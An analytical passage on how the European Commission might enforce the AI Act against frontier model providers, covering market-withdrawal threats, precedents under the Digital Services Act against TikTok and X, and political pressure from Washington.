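A company can lose much more from having a model restricted or withdrawn than from a fine. If the provider in the example earned a quarter of its turnover in the EU, it would take in about €417 million there each month. If all its models were withdrawn, its lost sales would exceed the maximum fine after a little over six weeks. Even a 2 per cent chance of losing the EU market for six months would mean an expected loss of €50 million in sales.

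Companies will discount this threat because carrying it out would also hurt European firms that have built the model into their products. The provider could also reduce its losses by offering an older model. The threat is more believable against a new model that few customers depend on yet, so officials have reason to read Model Reports in the first weeks after release.

The Commission has at least talked about using the power. In September, etailment reports, a spokesman reminded providers of it and said it was high time they got their most advanced models under control. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen went further in October and said a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market.

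### Lessons from the Digital Services Act

The Commission has already acted quickly under another law, the Digital Services Act. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission asked for the risk assessment that the law requires before such a launch, and TikTok missed the deadline. Within days the Commission opened proceedings and announced that it intended to suspend the rewards. TikTok withdrew them two days later, and in August the Commission made TikTok's promise not to bring them back legally binding. This is the most encouraging precedent for the AI Office, because a missing risk assessment was enough for the Commission to open proceedings and threaten a suspension.

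The case against X took much longer. The Commission sent its first request in October 2023, opened proceedings that December and imposed a fine of €120 million in December 2025. If the AI Office took as long after its first request, it would impose its first fine in October 2028, and the provider would probably have released several more models by then.

The Commission fined X for a misleading verification badge, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. Outsiders could observe all three on the website or by asking X for data. The Commission had not finished investigating how X handled illegal content, a question that depends far more on internal evidence. A case about a false Model Report would resemble that unfinished investigation.

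The Commission also uses the Digital Services Act when a problem involves AI. In January 2026 it opened an investigation of X over sexualised images made with Grok, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. On 2 December 2026 the AI Act's ban on apps that create fake nude images took effect. The same day, the Commission sent Google, Apple and Meta questions under the Digital Services Act about such apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). For the Digital Services Act, the Commission has experienced staff and the power to impose daily penalties and carry out inspections, so officials may prefer to use it when a model's provider also runs a large platform. OpenAI and Anthropic are mainly model developers, and the Commission would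 usually have to use the AI Act to deal with a false evaluation report.

### Pressure from Washington

Most of the providers concerned are American, and the US government has objected to European digital rules for years. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries with such rules. The Commission replied that the EU had a sovereign right to regulate business on its own territory. Three weeks after the fine on X, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the United States. Officials in Brussels know that a large fine on an American AI company could have consequences for trade and for them personally.

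Despite the earlier threats, the Commission fined Google in July under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. etailment reports that by mid-September Google had changed how it displays search results so that its other services no longer get preference. When AFP asked in October whether the AI Act was strong enough, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called the rules "fully fit for purpose" and said companies had already had to hand over information under them. He declined to give details, so outsiders cannot verify this.

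The politics of enforcement may also become easier. Virkkunen pointed out in November that several American states were investigating the AI companies too, which makes it harder to present the Commission's questions as an attack on American business. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress that month, partly because of voters' concerns about AI. Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss international rules with the new Congress, though she expected it to take time.

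The American government can obstruct an inspection more directly by restricting exports of a model. It did this with Mythos, and the EU's cybersecurity agency could test the model only after months of negotiation, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026). An EU official told AFP that this could happen again. Article 101 allows a fine only if a provider acted "intentionally or negligently", and a provider in that position would argue that it did neither because its own government had forbidden it to give access. The Commission might lose that argument, but it would have a much better case for keeping the model off the European market until its officials could test it.
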